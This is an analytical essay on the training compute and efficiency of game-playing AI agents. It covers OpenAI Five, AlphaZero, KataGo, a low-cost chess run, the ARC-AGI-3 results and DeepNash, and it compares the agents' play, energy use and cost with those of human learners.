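OpenAI lists Rerun beside AlphaZero's improvement on AlphaGo Zero as an example of falling training compute, and *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* gives it an efficiency doubling time of 25 days. There is a reasonable case for this. Rerun reached at least the same strength at the same game with a fifth of the compute, which fits the usual definition of an efficiency gain. The larger network and better settings were real discoveries that anyone training such an agent afterwards could use. The fivefold figure may be too low, because Rerun was clearly stronger than OpenAI Five by the time its training stopped.

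The starting figure of 770 petaflop/s-days includes compute that OpenAI Five used to train on older versions of Dota 2 and to relearn whatever the updates changed. It therefore doesn't measure what the methods of June 2018 would have needed to master the April 2019 version of the game. Hernandez and Brown acknowledge in their appendix that a "hard to pin portion" of the extra compute came from the changing game. To isolate that portion, someone would have to train an agent from scratch on the final game with the original network and settings, and OpenAI did not report such a run.

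The 25-day doubling time is harder to defend. It covers the two months after the match, but the team made the improvements over the preceding ten months. The doubling time from the start of OpenAI Five to the end of Rerun is about 160 days, even if all of the saving was algorithmic. A 25-day doubling time sustained for a year would cut training compute by a factor of about 25,000. Hernandez and Brown warn that their Go and Dota figures come from short periods and mostly from single research groups, and so belong to a different regime from their seven-year trend in image recognition.

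Rerun's saving is better attributed mostly to hindsight, with an unknown share due to better algorithms. Rerun's 150 petaflop/s-days is the right starting point for estimating the price of repeating a finished project. For a team attempting something new, 970 petaflop/s-days is a better guide, though it leaves out the smaller experiments. A forecast that starts from 770 petaflop/s-days and ends at a cleanly repeated run will show a fivefold fall in compute even without any technical progress.

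### Checklist for a published training cost

1. Identify the exact run, because one name can cover several.
2. Find out whether the money rents hardware, covers a share of its purchase price or buys it outright. For AlphaGo Zero, renting cost about seven times as much as the run's share of a purchase.
3. Check that the price and the chip count use the same unit. A "TPU" can be one chip or a board of four.
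4. Note the date of the prices, any discount and the year of the dollars.
5. List the machines included. Some published totals cover only the network updates.
6. Ask whether the figure covers the final run or the whole project, and whether it includes staff. The question comes up well beyond games. In February 2025 Hassabis called the notion that the Chinese company DeepSeek had developed its AI system for under $6 million "exaggerated and a little bit misleading", as Sun and Mackenzie (2025), in *Google AI chief says DeepSeek’s cost claims are ‘exaggerated’*, report.
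7. Divide the total FLOP by the number of chips and the seconds they ran. If the result is above the chip's peak speed, the estimate is wrong. If it is below about 10% of the peak, the estimate may include too many chips, as the $3 million figure for AlphaGo Zero probably does.

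## Comparing the agent with a human learner

People often conclude that self-play agents learn very inefficiently compared with human players. The two can be compared by how much each learner plays, how much energy it uses or how much money it costs. Even for the same agent, the gap between agent and human can differ by a factor of a thousand or more depending on the measure.

### Amount of play

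OpenAI Five played 45,000 years of Dota 2, or about 394 million hours. The usual figure for a human comes from Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI. BGR's *AI Bots From A Lab Backed By Elon Musk* quotes him as assuming that it takes at least 12,000 hours to become a professional, and PCGamesInsider.biz gives the upper end of his range as 20,000. OpenAI Five therefore played about 20,000 to 33,000 times as much as a person who turns professional.

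Brockman also said that the agents played "100 human lifetimes of experience every single day". By a lifetime he meant the time it takes to turn professional. In 2018 the agents played 180 years of games a day, or 1.6 million hours. That is 79 to 131 times a professional's practice, but only a little over two human lifespans.

The ratio depends on what counts as play. A person controls one hero and OpenAI Five controls a team of five, so counting each hero's experience separately makes the ratio five times larger. But much of OpenAI Five's play was on older versions of the game, and Rerun, which OpenAI later trained from scratch, needed less play. Between August 2018 and April 2019, OpenAI Five played roughly 50 years of the game per petaflop/s-day. At that rate, Rerun's 150 petaflop/s-days would have produced about 7,500 years of play, or 3,300 to 5,500 times a professional's practice.

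Brockman's range is an informal estimate, but being off by a factor of two would not change the conclusion. OpenAI wrote that so much experience "can be impractical outside of a game or simulated environment", and called reducing it a next challenge for reinforcement learning.

### Energy and money

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so it uses about 200 kWh over 10,000 hours of practice. Braun's low-cost chess run used eight consumer GPUs for about 2.5 days, or about 480 GPU-hours. At an assumed 200 watts per GPU, that is 96 kWh, about half the brain's total. At 350 watts, it would be 168 kWh, still less than the brain's total.

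The chess program nevertheless played far more games than a person could. It trained on about 209 million positions, or roughly two million games. Someone who spends 10,000 hours on one-hour games plays 10,000 games, so the program played about 200 times as many. It still used less energy in total, because each of its games used about 0.05 watt-hours, while a human brain uses 20 watt-hours during an hour-long game.

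OpenAI Five had no such advantage. If it used its maximum of about 3,000 GPUs for all 180 days, at 250 watts each, they would have consumed about 3.2 million kWh, or 8 watt-hours per hour of play. The processors that ran the game add a similar amount. The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018) reports 128,000 CPU cores for the system that played 180 years a day. That is about two core-hours per hour of play, or 10 watt-hours at an assumed 5 watts per core. The machines therefore used about as much energy per hour of Dota 2 as one human brain does, so the ratio of the agent's energy use to a human learner's is nearly as large as the ratio of their hours of play.

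The comparison in dollars depends mostly on the price of a person's time. At $15 an hour, 12,000 to 20,000 hours cost $180,000 to $300,000. At Google's 2018 rental rate for TPUs, OpenAI Five's updates would cost about $2 million. Updates made up about 30% of the total cost, so the whole run would cost roughly $7 million, or less than two cents per hour of play.

| | OpenAI Five against a professional | Braun's chess program against a player with 10,000 hours |
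|---|---|---|
| Play | 20,000–33,000 times as much | About 200 times as much |
| Energy | 18,000–30,000 times as much | About half as much |
| Money, at $15 an hour for the person | 23–38 times as much | About 3,500 times less |

The agent and the human differ in playing strength in these comparisons, and the energy figures depend on what is counted. The brain uses its 20 watts whether or not a person is playing, so practice adds very little. Counting the whole body, which uses about 100 watts, would raise the human total for 10,000 hours to 1,000 kWh. The agent's chess figure leaves out CPUs, cooling and all the experiments before the final run. If the money comparison counted only the brain's energy for the human, priced as electricity at $0.15 per kWh, the human's cost of learning chess would be $30 instead of $150,000.

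### Why people need so little play

*Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) tested how much people rely on prior knowledge, starting with a simple game in which a robot climbs ladders to reach a princess. Forty people, who received no instructions, finished it in just under a minute on average, using about 3,000 action inputs. Another forty played a version with unfamiliar textures in place of the recognisable pictures and needed two minutes and 6,500 inputs. A reinforcement learning agent needed about four million inputs for either version. The agent received a curiosity reward for exploring, because a standard method did not come close to finishing in ten million steps.

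The main experiment used a larger game, in which the player has to fetch a key and take it to a door while avoiding spikes and an enemy. The versions of the game differed in appearance or controls but had the same layout, reward and shortest route. A different group of 120 people played each version.

| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths | Distinct game states visited |
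|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Plain coloured blocks replace the objects | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Background texture disguises platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Objects have misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| Disguised platforms and ladders also all look different | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
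| Decoy blocks hide which blocks are objects | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All of these visual cues removed | 20 | 40 | About 27,000 |

Knowing what a key looks like mattered less than expecting distinct objects to be worth exploring and similar-looking things to behave alike. In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door, but when plain blocks replaced the objects, only 42 of 120 people reached the key first. Either turning the game on its side, so that gravity pulled sideways, or reversing the arrow keys raised the average time to about three minutes.

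To check whether the altered versions were simply harder to see, Dubey and colleagues ran the curiosity-driven agent on similar versions of the smaller game. Hiding the objects or their meaning made no significant difference. The agent needed nearly twice as many steps only when similar things looked different, probably because its type of network has a built-in tendency to treat similar patterns alike. The step counts are averages over successful training runs only.

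Removing the visual cues made people about eleven times slower, while the agent in the simple game needed over a thousand times as many inputs as people. These figures suggest that visual knowledge explains only part of the gap, but they come from different games, so they don't show exactly how much. In the hardest version, players still knew how falling objects behave and what the arrow keys do. The elevenfold figure may also be too low, since many people gave up on that version and the researchers had to raise the payment from $1 to $2.25.

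Prior knowledge can also mislead. In another small game, 30 people went straight to a princess, which ended the game, and missed rewards hidden elsewhere. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

Lake and colleagues argued in 2017 that people learn quickly because they build causal models of what they see, using an intuitive understanding of physics and of other people's goals. Also in 2017, Tsividis and colleagues recorded people learning several Atari games to a good level within minutes, while the best agents took hundreds of hours. In 2021 Tsividis and other colleagues built EMPA, an agent that learns causal models of games. It represented its theory of a game's rules as a small program, tested the theory by exploring, and used it to plan. EMPA learned about as efficiently as people on 90 Atari-style games, but its designers had supplied concepts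 such as objects, agents and goals.

### From two hours of Atari to ARC-AGI-3

Atari games became the standard test of learning from little play. DQN, the DeepMind agent that made them popular as a test, trained on 200 million frames of each game. That is 926 hours of play at 60 frames a second, while the human testers it was compared with practised for about two hours. A later test gives agents the same two hours on each of 26 games.

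EfficientZero, which adapted AlphaZero's combination of a network and tree search to Atari, passed the testers' average score on this test in 2021. Bigger, Better, Faster (BBF) also passed it in 2023, without using search. BBF used a much larger network than earlier agents of its kind, and The Decoder reports that it could train on a single data-centre GPU. Across 55 Atari games, it roughly matched systems trained on 500 times as much data.

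BBF's average score was above human level, but it still scored below human level in some of the 26 games. The test is also weak evidence of how well these methods would work on unfamiliar games, because researchers have spent years adjusting them to the same well-known set.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, uses games that the player has never seen. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), each game is a series of puzzles on a 64 × 64 grid, and the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. The foundation tested candidate games on 486 members of the public. It kept a game only if at least two of about ten people finished every level on their first attempt, so some people may be unable to solve a game that is described as solvable by humans. Successful attempts took a median of 8.1 minutes.

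The score measures sample efficiency, because it depends on the number of actions. If a person completes a level in h actions and the agent takes a, the agent scores (h ÷ a)² for that level, with a cap for unusually short solutions. An agent that takes 100 actions where a person took 10 scores 1%. Later levels count for more, and reasoning between actions doesn't affect the score. The official test stops an agent once it has used five times the median human number of actions on a level. A score near zero therefore shows that the agent failed within that limit, but not how many more actions it would have needed.

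The best model at launch, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that the next models from OpenAI and Anthropic also stayed below 1%. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in one that let it keep its earlier reasoning, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It took fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. In December, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with retained reasoning and 70.3% in the standard setup, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%.

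Some of the early gap came from how the models were tested. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 scored three times as high when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. *DiG-bench* (2026) recreated the logic of five public games as text. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40% on the official test at launch, cleared every level of the text versions, and people no longer finished in fewer steps. The public games are easier than the official ones, and some of their spatial logic was lost in the conversion to text, so this result doesn't show that the format explains the whole gap.

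GPT-6 Astra also worked somewhat like EMPA. It wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state and planning. Unlike EMPA, it got its general knowledge from training on a vast amount of other material.

Pre-training makes ARC-AGI-3 a poor guide to the cost of self-play, because the action count leaves out everything the model learned beforehand, just as a person's eight minutes leave out what they learned in childhood. Agents that learned each game from scratch had done much worse. The winner of a 2025 preview contest, a small network that used reinforcement learning to find actions that changed the screen, scored 12.58%. However, a pre-trained model can run on little compute. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports a score of 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard using one GPU for nine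 hours, without training the model on the test games.

GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than most people but cost at least sixteen times as much per game. Test participants received $115–140 for a session in which they completed about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved, or roughly $18–21 per solved game. The model's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or $342 each.

### Is the comparison fair?

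One objection is that the agent starts from nothing. People have evolved eyes, hands and a brain that learns quickly, and by the time they first play Dota 2 they have spent years learning about objects, distance and other people's intentions. They can also read guides and watch experts.

Twenty years of childhood, at 16 waking hours a day, come to about 117,000 hours. Even if all of them are added to a professional's practice, OpenAI Five still has about 3,000 times as much experience. Evolution may matter more than childhood, but nobody knows how to express it in hours of Dota 2. Both affect the compute needed to train an agent only if its designers can build in some of the same knowledge using little compute.

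The agent had help too. At each step, Berner and colleagues gave OpenAI Five about 16,000 numbers describing everything available to its team, whereas a person has to read a screen and click around the map. It could also calculate the exact range of an attack, as The Register notes. It bought items according to hand-written rules and was rewarded for more than winning. It had to master only 17 of the game's 117 heroes. In a trial with up to 25 heroes, it reached about the 95th percentile of players but was learning too slowly to reach professional level in time for the match.

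The agent's reaction time averaged 217 milliseconds, slightly faster than the roughly 250 of a typical person, though professionals may be faster than that. Berner and colleagues think the differences in input did not significantly bias the results of its games against humans. They left out the screen partly because drawing every frame would have multiplied the project's computing needs many times over. An agent that saw the screen as a person does would therefore have needed much more computing to train, even if it had needed no extra play.

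Both objections are sound. Human background knowledge is a good reason not to treat the play ratio as a measure of how well each learner's algorithm works. We also shouldn't take the agent's victory as evidence that it could do everything a human player does, since it received clean inputs. Neither objection changes what OpenAI's training run cost.

### Would learning from less play save compute?

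If an agent could learn Dota 2 in 20,000 hours of play, the compute used per hour would hardly matter. Smaller gains in sample efficiency are less certain to reduce total compute, because an agent often learns more from each game by doing more computing per game. Cutting Atari play from 926 hours to two reduces the total only if each remaining hour takes less than 463 times as much compute as before. According to The Decoder, BBF met that condition comfortably, needing significantly less compute than older methods.

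Reusing data is the simplest way to reduce the play an agent needs, but it slowed OpenAI Five's learning. In small experiments early in training, Berner and colleagues found that using each piece of experience eight times could prevent the agent from becoming competent. Suppose that using each piece of experience twice doubles the number of updates needed. Each update then requires half as much new play, so the total amount of play stays the same. With updates at 30% of the original compute cost, the total cost rises by 30%.

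An agent can also use less compute per hour of play by making fewer decisions. *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation* (Orenstein, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of DQN that chooses how long to repeat each action and receives a small penalty for every new decision. It made 3.6 decisions per second of game time on average, compared with 12 for ordinary DQN. Both agents trained for 40 million decisions, so they used about the same compute, but the new one played for roughly 3,100 hours instead of 926. It scored higher in 75% of the 46 games compared. It learned less efficiently per hour of play, but once trained it needed less than a third of the compute to play for the same length of time.

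In its standard runs on ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% at medium reasoning effort, for $48,090, and 62.7% at maximum effort, for $26,098. The maximum-effort run cost less because the model finished games in fewer actions, which required fewer model calls. These are the costs of using a trained model, and more reasoning may not save money during training.

The compute saved by reducing play also depends on how much compute it takes to run the game itself. Running Go takes a negligible amount, so halving the number of games while doubling the search for each move saves nothing. Running Dota 2 took about 30% of the compute budget, so halving the play while doubling the compute used to choose each action, and leaving the updates unchanged, would have saved about 15%.

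## Measuring savings at equal strength in Go and chess

A cheaper training run is evidence of progress only if its agent plays as well as the expensive one did. To find how much cheaper a level of play has become, hold the strength fixed and compare the compute:

1. Choose a strength, such as that of a published program.
2. For each date, find the run that had reached this strength with the least training compute. Count only the compute used up to that point.
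3. Divide the earlier figure by the later one.

The cut-off in step 2 matters because developers usually keep training after their program has passed the older one. Suppose an old run needed 1,000 petaflop/s-days to reach some level, and a new run passed that level after 100 petaflop/s-days but continued to 300. The saving at equal strength is tenfold, but dividing the old total by the new total would give only 3.3.

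It also helps to compare the programs at a strength where both were still improving quickly. Near the end of a run, ratings rise so slowly that a small error in the rating becomes a large error in the estimated compute. Late in training, Braun's chess program improved by only 3 Elo between the first and second halves of a nine-hour stretch, while a 100-game match measured its rating to within about 45 Elo.

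### What makes two strengths equal

Elo measures strength relative to a pool of opponents, so both programs have to face the same opponents. Perfect solvers allow an absolute measure in some small games, but none exists for full-size Go or chess. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer, 2026) tested agents for Connect Four and 7 × 7 Hex against perfect solvers. It found that a method without any tree search in training judged positions more accurately than AlphaZero's method, played competitively, and needed much less training compute.

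Equal ratings can hide a weakness shared by every program in the rating pool. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that the cyclic attack beats KataGo, ELF OpenGo and several other superhuman programs. A saving measured at equal Elo is therefore a reduction in the compute needed to beat ordinary opponents.

Both programs should also use the same amount of search when they play. In *KataGo 1.9.0 released!*, KataGo's author, lightvector, reported that better search made that version about 75 Elo stronger with the same network. In a comparison of old and new versions, this would look like a gain from training.

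Searching "equally hard" can mean running the same number of simulations or searching for the same time. Comparing networks at the same number of simulations favours large, slow ones. KataGo's training site rates networks at equal simulations, and estimates that each doubling of speed is worth 150 to 250 Elo. A network that runs half as fast therefore needs a rating lead of about 150 to 250 Elo to be equally strong when both have the same time.

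Finally, the two compute figures have to cover the same things. If a run starts from a trained network, its total should include the compute used to train that network. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* describes training KataGo for a week on 28 GPUs to specialise in a single difficult Go problem. The run started from KataGo's strongest existing network, so that week accounts for only part of the compute needed to learn the problem.

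### AlphaZero against AlphaGo Zero

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* estimates that AlphaZero needed 8 times less compute than AlphaGo Zero to reach the same level in Go. The calculation has two parts. AlphaZero's whole run used 4.4 times less compute, and AlphaZero reached AlphaGo Zero's level after 390,000 of its 700,000 training steps:

4.4 × (700,000 ÷ 390,000) = 7.9.

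The second part assumes that every step cost about the same. That is reasonable, because AlphaZero's network size and number of simulations stayed constant.

The larger problem is that the calculation may mix AlphaGo Zero's two runs. The factor of 4.4 refers to the 40-day run, but DeepMind's 2017 AlphaZero paper compared AlphaZero's strength with that of the three-day run. AlphaZero's first 390,000 steps used 56% of its 3.5–4.2 × 10²² FLOP, or 2.0–2.3 × 10²² FLOP. The three-day run used 2–3 × 10²² FLOP. These figures imply a saving of at most 1.5-fold, and possibly none.

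It is also unclear whether the step count describes AlphaZero's 34-hour run, to which the factor of 4.4 applies, or its later 13-day run. The eightfold figure is too uncertain to use in a forecast.

### KataGo against ELF OpenGo

KataGo and ELF OpenGo make a better pair because they trained on the same model of GPU (Nvidia's V100) and then played each other. ELF used 2,000 GPUs for 13 to 14 days to produce its final network, or about 74 GPU-years. KataGo trained for 19 days on at most 28 GPUs and played 4.2 million games. That run took about 1.4 GPU-years, so ELF used about 53 times as much GPU time.

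Wu compared KataGo with ELF in three matches of 400 games each. KataGo won 239 games when both sides ran 1,600 simulations a move, and 246 and 254 in the two matches at equal time. These scores imply a lead of 69 to 96 Elo, with a margin of error of about 36. Since KataGo was slightly stronger, it must have reached ELF's level with a little less than its full 1.4 GPU-years.

GPU time depends partly on how well each team used its chips, so Wu also compared the number of network evaluations. He weighted each evaluation by the number of blocks times the square of the number of channels, which is roughly proportional to the arithmetic it requires. This comparison also gave a factor of about 50.

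However, Leela Zero, a volunteer project that also copied DeepMind's method, reached this level with less compute than ELF. By the same measure, KataGo was about 10 times as efficient as Leela Zero, so comparing it with the most efficient earlier run gives a saving closer to 10 times than to 50. Ten is probably too low, because Leela Zero's final network was twice as deep as KataGo's, which helped it in games at equal simulations. Leela Zero also trained on some of ELF's games, and Wu did not count the compute used to generate them.

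### Where KataGo's saving came from

To measure how much training each technique saved, Wu trained KataGo without it for about two days and worked out how much longer the weaker version would need to match the full version's strength.

| Technique | What it does | Elo lost without it | Training time without it | Share of measured gain | Specific to Go? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership and score targets | The network also predicts who will own each point and the final score | 190 | 1.65× | 23% | Yes |
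| Global pooling | Some layers receive averages and maximums taken over the whole board | 176 | 1.60× | 21% | No |
| Go features | The input marks details such as capturable stones; small rule changes shorten the end of the game | 161 | 1.55× | 20% | Yes |
| Varied search size | Only a quarter of turns get a full search | 87 | 1.37× | 14% | No |
| Predicting the reply | The network also predicts the opponent's next move | 74 | 1.30× | 12% | No |
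| Forced exploration | The search tries unlikely moves, then removes the wasted visits from the training target | 53 | 1.25× | 10% | No |

The factors multiply to 9.1. The general techniques account for 3.6 of this and the Go-specific ones for 2.6. (The shares in the table use logarithms, so that they add up to 100%.)

If a program loses a game after misjudging one corner, the result alone doesn't show where the mistake was. The ownership target does, because the network makes a prediction for every point on the board, so it needs fewer games to correct the mistake. Wu suggests that the same approach should help beyond Go, whenever an outcome is made up of smaller parts that the network can predict.

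Forced exploration deals with a different problem. AlphaZero adds random noise to its move probabilities so that the search will try unexpected moves, but one bad first impression can end the search of a good move. KataGo therefore gives each move that the search has tried at least

√(2 × P × N)

simulations, where P is the move's probability after the noise and N is the total number of simulations so far. A move with a 1% probability gets at least three or four out of 600. Most such moves really are bad, so KataGo subtracts the extra visits before it trains the network to imitate the search.

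The measured techniques leave a factor of about 5.5 unexplained. Wu suspects that several of them became more valuable later in training, and that better engineering explains some of the rest.

Growing the network during training probably helped too, though he did not test it separately. KataGo began with 6 blocks of 96 channels and reached AlphaZero's size, 20 blocks of 256 channels, only after seven and a half days. An evaluation with the first network took a twenty-fourth as much compute as one with the last, by the blocks-times-channels-squared rule.

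### KataGo since 2020

In November 2020, KataGo began a public training run on volunteers' computers, starting from the final network of a run that had ended that June. By November 2026, according to KataGo's training site, 1,520 people had contributed 106 million games, 25 times as many as in the 19-day run.

In 2022 KataGo replaced tree search with graph search, which can share work between different move orders that lead to the same position. KataGo's *Releases* describes a more efficient type of network that the program adopted in 2023. The first of these networks was about as strong as the previous 60-block ones and ran faster. In March 2026 a contributor trained another strong network, mostly on KataGo's existing public games, with a new optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters).

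In August 2026 the run started switching its self-play to transformers, the type of network behind large language models. KataGo's developers call them stronger and more efficient than all its earlier networks. In September they added that training problems were probably still holding the transformers back.

None of this gives a new figure for the compute needed to reach ELF's strength, because the public run started from an already trained network and aimed for the strongest possible program. Measuring how much compute has been saved since 2019 would require training a network from scratch with current methods and stopping when it matched ELF.

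### A chess program trained for $43

Braun's chess study of September 2026 started from random play. Its final run used eight RTX 4070 SUPER consumer GPUs for 2.5 days. Renting the whole machine cost $0.72 an hour, or $43.20 in total. The program completed 3.25 million games, but many of them began partway through an earlier game, so they equal about two million full-length games.

To rate the program, Braun played it against Stockfish 13, a leading conventional chess engine, and limited the number of positions Stockfish could examine. A published calibration assigns Stockfish a rating of 3,230 at 200,000 positions per move. With 100,000 searches per move, Braun's program won 25 games against it, drew 56 and lost 19, a score of 53%:

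3,230 + 400 × log₁₀(0.53 ÷ 0.47) = 3,251.

The 95% interval is 3,206 to 3,297, but it excludes calibration error. At 100 searches per move, ratings measured against two Stockfish opponents differed by 128 Elo. At 100,000 searches, ratings measured against two opponents differed by only 4 Elo.

Several choices made the run cheap:

- The network was small, with 6.3 million parameters, and an even smaller one played the early games. Part of the saving came from scoring moves by their start and end squares. In one test this needed 50,000 parameters, where a plain list of moves needed 484,000.
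- The search grew from 300 to 600 simulations per move as the program improved.
- About half the games started from earlier positions in which the search had found a promising move that nobody had played.
- Training favoured positions where the search had disagreed most with the network.
- The network did most of its arithmetic with 8-bit integers. In one test it evaluated 135,000 positions a second this way, compared with 99,000 in 16-bit arithmetic.

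The switch to 8-bit arithmetic lowers the price of a run without changing the number of operations, so comparing FLOP alone would miss the saving. Braun can't say how much each choice added to the final strength, because most of the tests were short or used stored games.

Some promising ideas failed. A system that learned which positions to search more matched the moves of a deep search more closely, but the program trained with it was 60 to 100 Elo weaker. Graph search, which KataGo had adopted for Go, avoided less than 0.2% of network evaluations in a chess test and made the search 8% slower. Chess positions with the same pieces on the same squares can differ in castling rights or repetition history, so few are true duplicates.

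### Three failures

Braun describes three failures in detail. The first began when an earlier version of the system, to save compute, searched the late positions of very long games less and left them out of the main training data. The program then failed to learn how to finish off a won game, and around 30% of games reached the move limit. The system guessed the results of these games with a shallow search, and over a third of new training positions were labelled with such guesses. The poor guesses made the program even worse at finishing games. Braun restored the endgame positions and ran a full search at the move limit. Play recovered, though other changes made at the same time may have helped.

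The second failure was a software fault. After each block of training, the system loaded the new parameters into a version of the network compiled for speed. The compiler reported success, but the compiled network's outputs no longer matched the original's. Even loading the same parameters twice produced different outputs. The system now compares the two networks' predictions on real positions.

In the third case, the system switched to a larger network because it had a lower training error. Its error was lower only because it had trained for longer on the same games, and it was about 270 Elo weaker than the network it replaced. A larger network now has to score at least 48% in two consecutive matches before the system switches to it.

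All three faults would have been hard to see in the usual measures of speed and training error, and finding them took matches and direct checks.

### How far the chess run undercuts AlphaZero

| | AlphaZero, chess | Braun |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 5,000 TPUs for play, 64 for updates | 8 consumer GPUs |
| Duration | 9 hours | 60 hours |
| Games | 44 million | 3.25 million |
| Simulations per move | 800 | 300, rising to 600 |
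| FLOP per evaluation | 3.0 × 10⁹ | 0.45 × 10⁹, later 0.83 × 10⁹ |
| Training compute | 1.0 × 10²² FLOP | 5–8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP |

The last two figures for Braun's run follow from the size of the networks and the estimated 100 billion simulations, and they count 8-bit operations as FLOP. AlphaZero used roughly 125 to 200 times as much compute as Braun's run. At Google's 2018 rental rate, its chess run would have cost about $300,000, or 7,000 times as much as Braun's. A lower price per operation accounts for the remaining factor of 35 to 56 in cost.

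These savings were not measured at equal strength, because the programs were given different amounts of search. In its 2017 match, AlphaZero had a minute per move and examined about 80,000 positions a second, or nearly five million per move. Braun's program had 100,000 searches. AlphaZero's opponent, Stockfish 8, examined about four billion positions per move, while Braun limited the newer Stockfish 13 to 200,000.

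AlphaZero beat its opponent with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, so it was probably the stronger player under those conditions. If its network was also stronger at equal search, AlphaZero must have passed the level of Braun's program before its nine hours of training ended, and the true saving in compute is less than a factor of 125 to 200.

The two networks' ratings look closer without search. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) lists AlphaZero's network at 1,620, and Braun's scored 1,658 or 1,717, depending on the opponent. But the ratings come from different pools, so the similarity may be a coincidence. To compare their strength reliably, both networks would have to play the same opponents with the same number of simulations.

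### Do transformers make training cheaper?

AlphaZero, ELF and Braun's program used convolutional networks, in which each layer combines information from neighbouring squares. A single transformer layer can combine information from squares any distance apart, which suits chess because a bishop can attack from across the board.

Monroe and Chalmers found that a transformer with 6 million parameters scored 2,105 without search. It was 485 Elo stronger than AlphaZero's network without search and used an eighth of the arithmetic per move. A larger transformer, with 243 million parameters, roughly matched an earlier transformer-based chess program with about a thirtieth of the arithmetic.

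Both savings are in the compute used to choose a move, not in training. The transformers learned from games that Leela Chess Zero, an open-source successor to AlphaZero, had already played. The larger transformer trained on 500 million games of about 200 positions each, generated with 600 simulations per position, which makes 6 × 10¹³ network evaluations. At about 10¹⁰ FLOP per evaluation, for a network of 100 million parameters, generating the games took around 6 × 10²³ FLOP, minus whatever evaluations the search could reuse. This is nearly twice the highest estimate for AlphaGo Zero. Training the transformer on those games took only about 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP.

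*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) improved the design by letting the network adjust how strongly squares influence one another according to the position on the board. In small networks, this matched a simpler way of representing the squares while using about 60% of the compute per evaluation. Without search, the paper's 191-million-parameter transformer scored 2,374 Elo, while a convolutional network of about the same size scored 2,096 and needed more arithmetic. Matovic, in *Lc0 Blog Post*, quotes an earlier Leela project report of a similar gap, nearly 300 Elo.

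With search, the advantage shrank to a little over 100 Elo, which was enough for versions of Leela with these transformers to beat Stockfish in several online tournaments. Braun found that doubling the search added about 81 Elo at moderate search sizes. If Leela gains at a similar rate, 100 Elo is worth roughly 2.4 times as much search.

Monroe and colleagues also found that transformers became almost equally strong whether they learned from games played by convolutional networks or by other transformers. The quality of play in those games seems to matter more than the type of network that produced it. If so, the better network for a self-play run is the one that produces good games with the least compute.

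Braun tested this trade-off on a small scale. One of the transformers used "smolgen", which *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) identifies as the Leela project's name for the position-dependent adjustment in *Chessformer*. This transformer predicted moves slightly better than a convolutional network with a similar number of parameters, but it evaluated positions at only 36% of the speed of a standard convolutional network and used about five times as much memory in training. Braun kept the convolutional network because it could play more games in the same 2.5 days.

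## Measuring savings in games with hidden information

Unlike in Go and chess, players in poker and the board game Stratego can't see the whole position, which makes self-play harder. This is because the value of an action depends on how often the player takes it, as Brown and Sandholm (2017) explain in their paper on Libratus, the first program to beat top professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em.

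If a poker player bets only with the best hands, opponents soon learn to fold, and the bets win almost nothing. Betting with some weak hands as well forces opponents to call now and then, so the strong hands earn more. The value of a bet with two aces therefore depends on what the player would have done with a weak hand such as a two and a seven. In chess, by contrast, a good move is good regardless of how often a player chooses it (Facebook AI, 2019).

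Ordinary search fails for the same reason. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* gives the example of a program that plays rock-paper-scissors by looking one move ahead. If it assumes the opponent picks each option a third of the time, its three moves are all worth zero. The program may then always play rock, and a real opponent will switch to paper.

Training can also cycle without improving, which is why AlphaStar needed its league. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by being the only one to change strategy. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy can't lose on average, provided the players alternate sides if one side has an advantage.

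### DeepNash

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, including a flag that the opponent must capture to win. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, both players see what the two pieces are, and the weaker one leaves the board. A Texas hold'em player can hold only 1,326 different hands, so a poker program can work out what it would do with each. A Stratego player can arrange the pieces in more than 10³³ ways, too many for a program to work through one by one.

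DeepMind's attempt at the game was DeepNash, which Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, trained without any search. To prevent cycling, they repeated three steps:

1. Choose a reference strategy and change the rewards. A player who takes action a now loses η × log(π(a) ÷ π_ref(a)), and the opponent gains the same amount. Here π(a) is the player's probability of taking the action, π_ref(a) is the reference strategy's probability, and η is 0.2.
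2. Train on the changed game. The penalty pulls both players towards the reference, so their strategies settle down.
3. Make the resulting strategy the new reference.

In the exact version of this method, the successive references provably approach a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

DeepNash trained on 1,024 TPU nodes. Because it played without search, only 256 of the nodes generated games, while the other 768 updated the network. The run made 7.21 million updates using 768 games each, or about 5.5 billion games in total.

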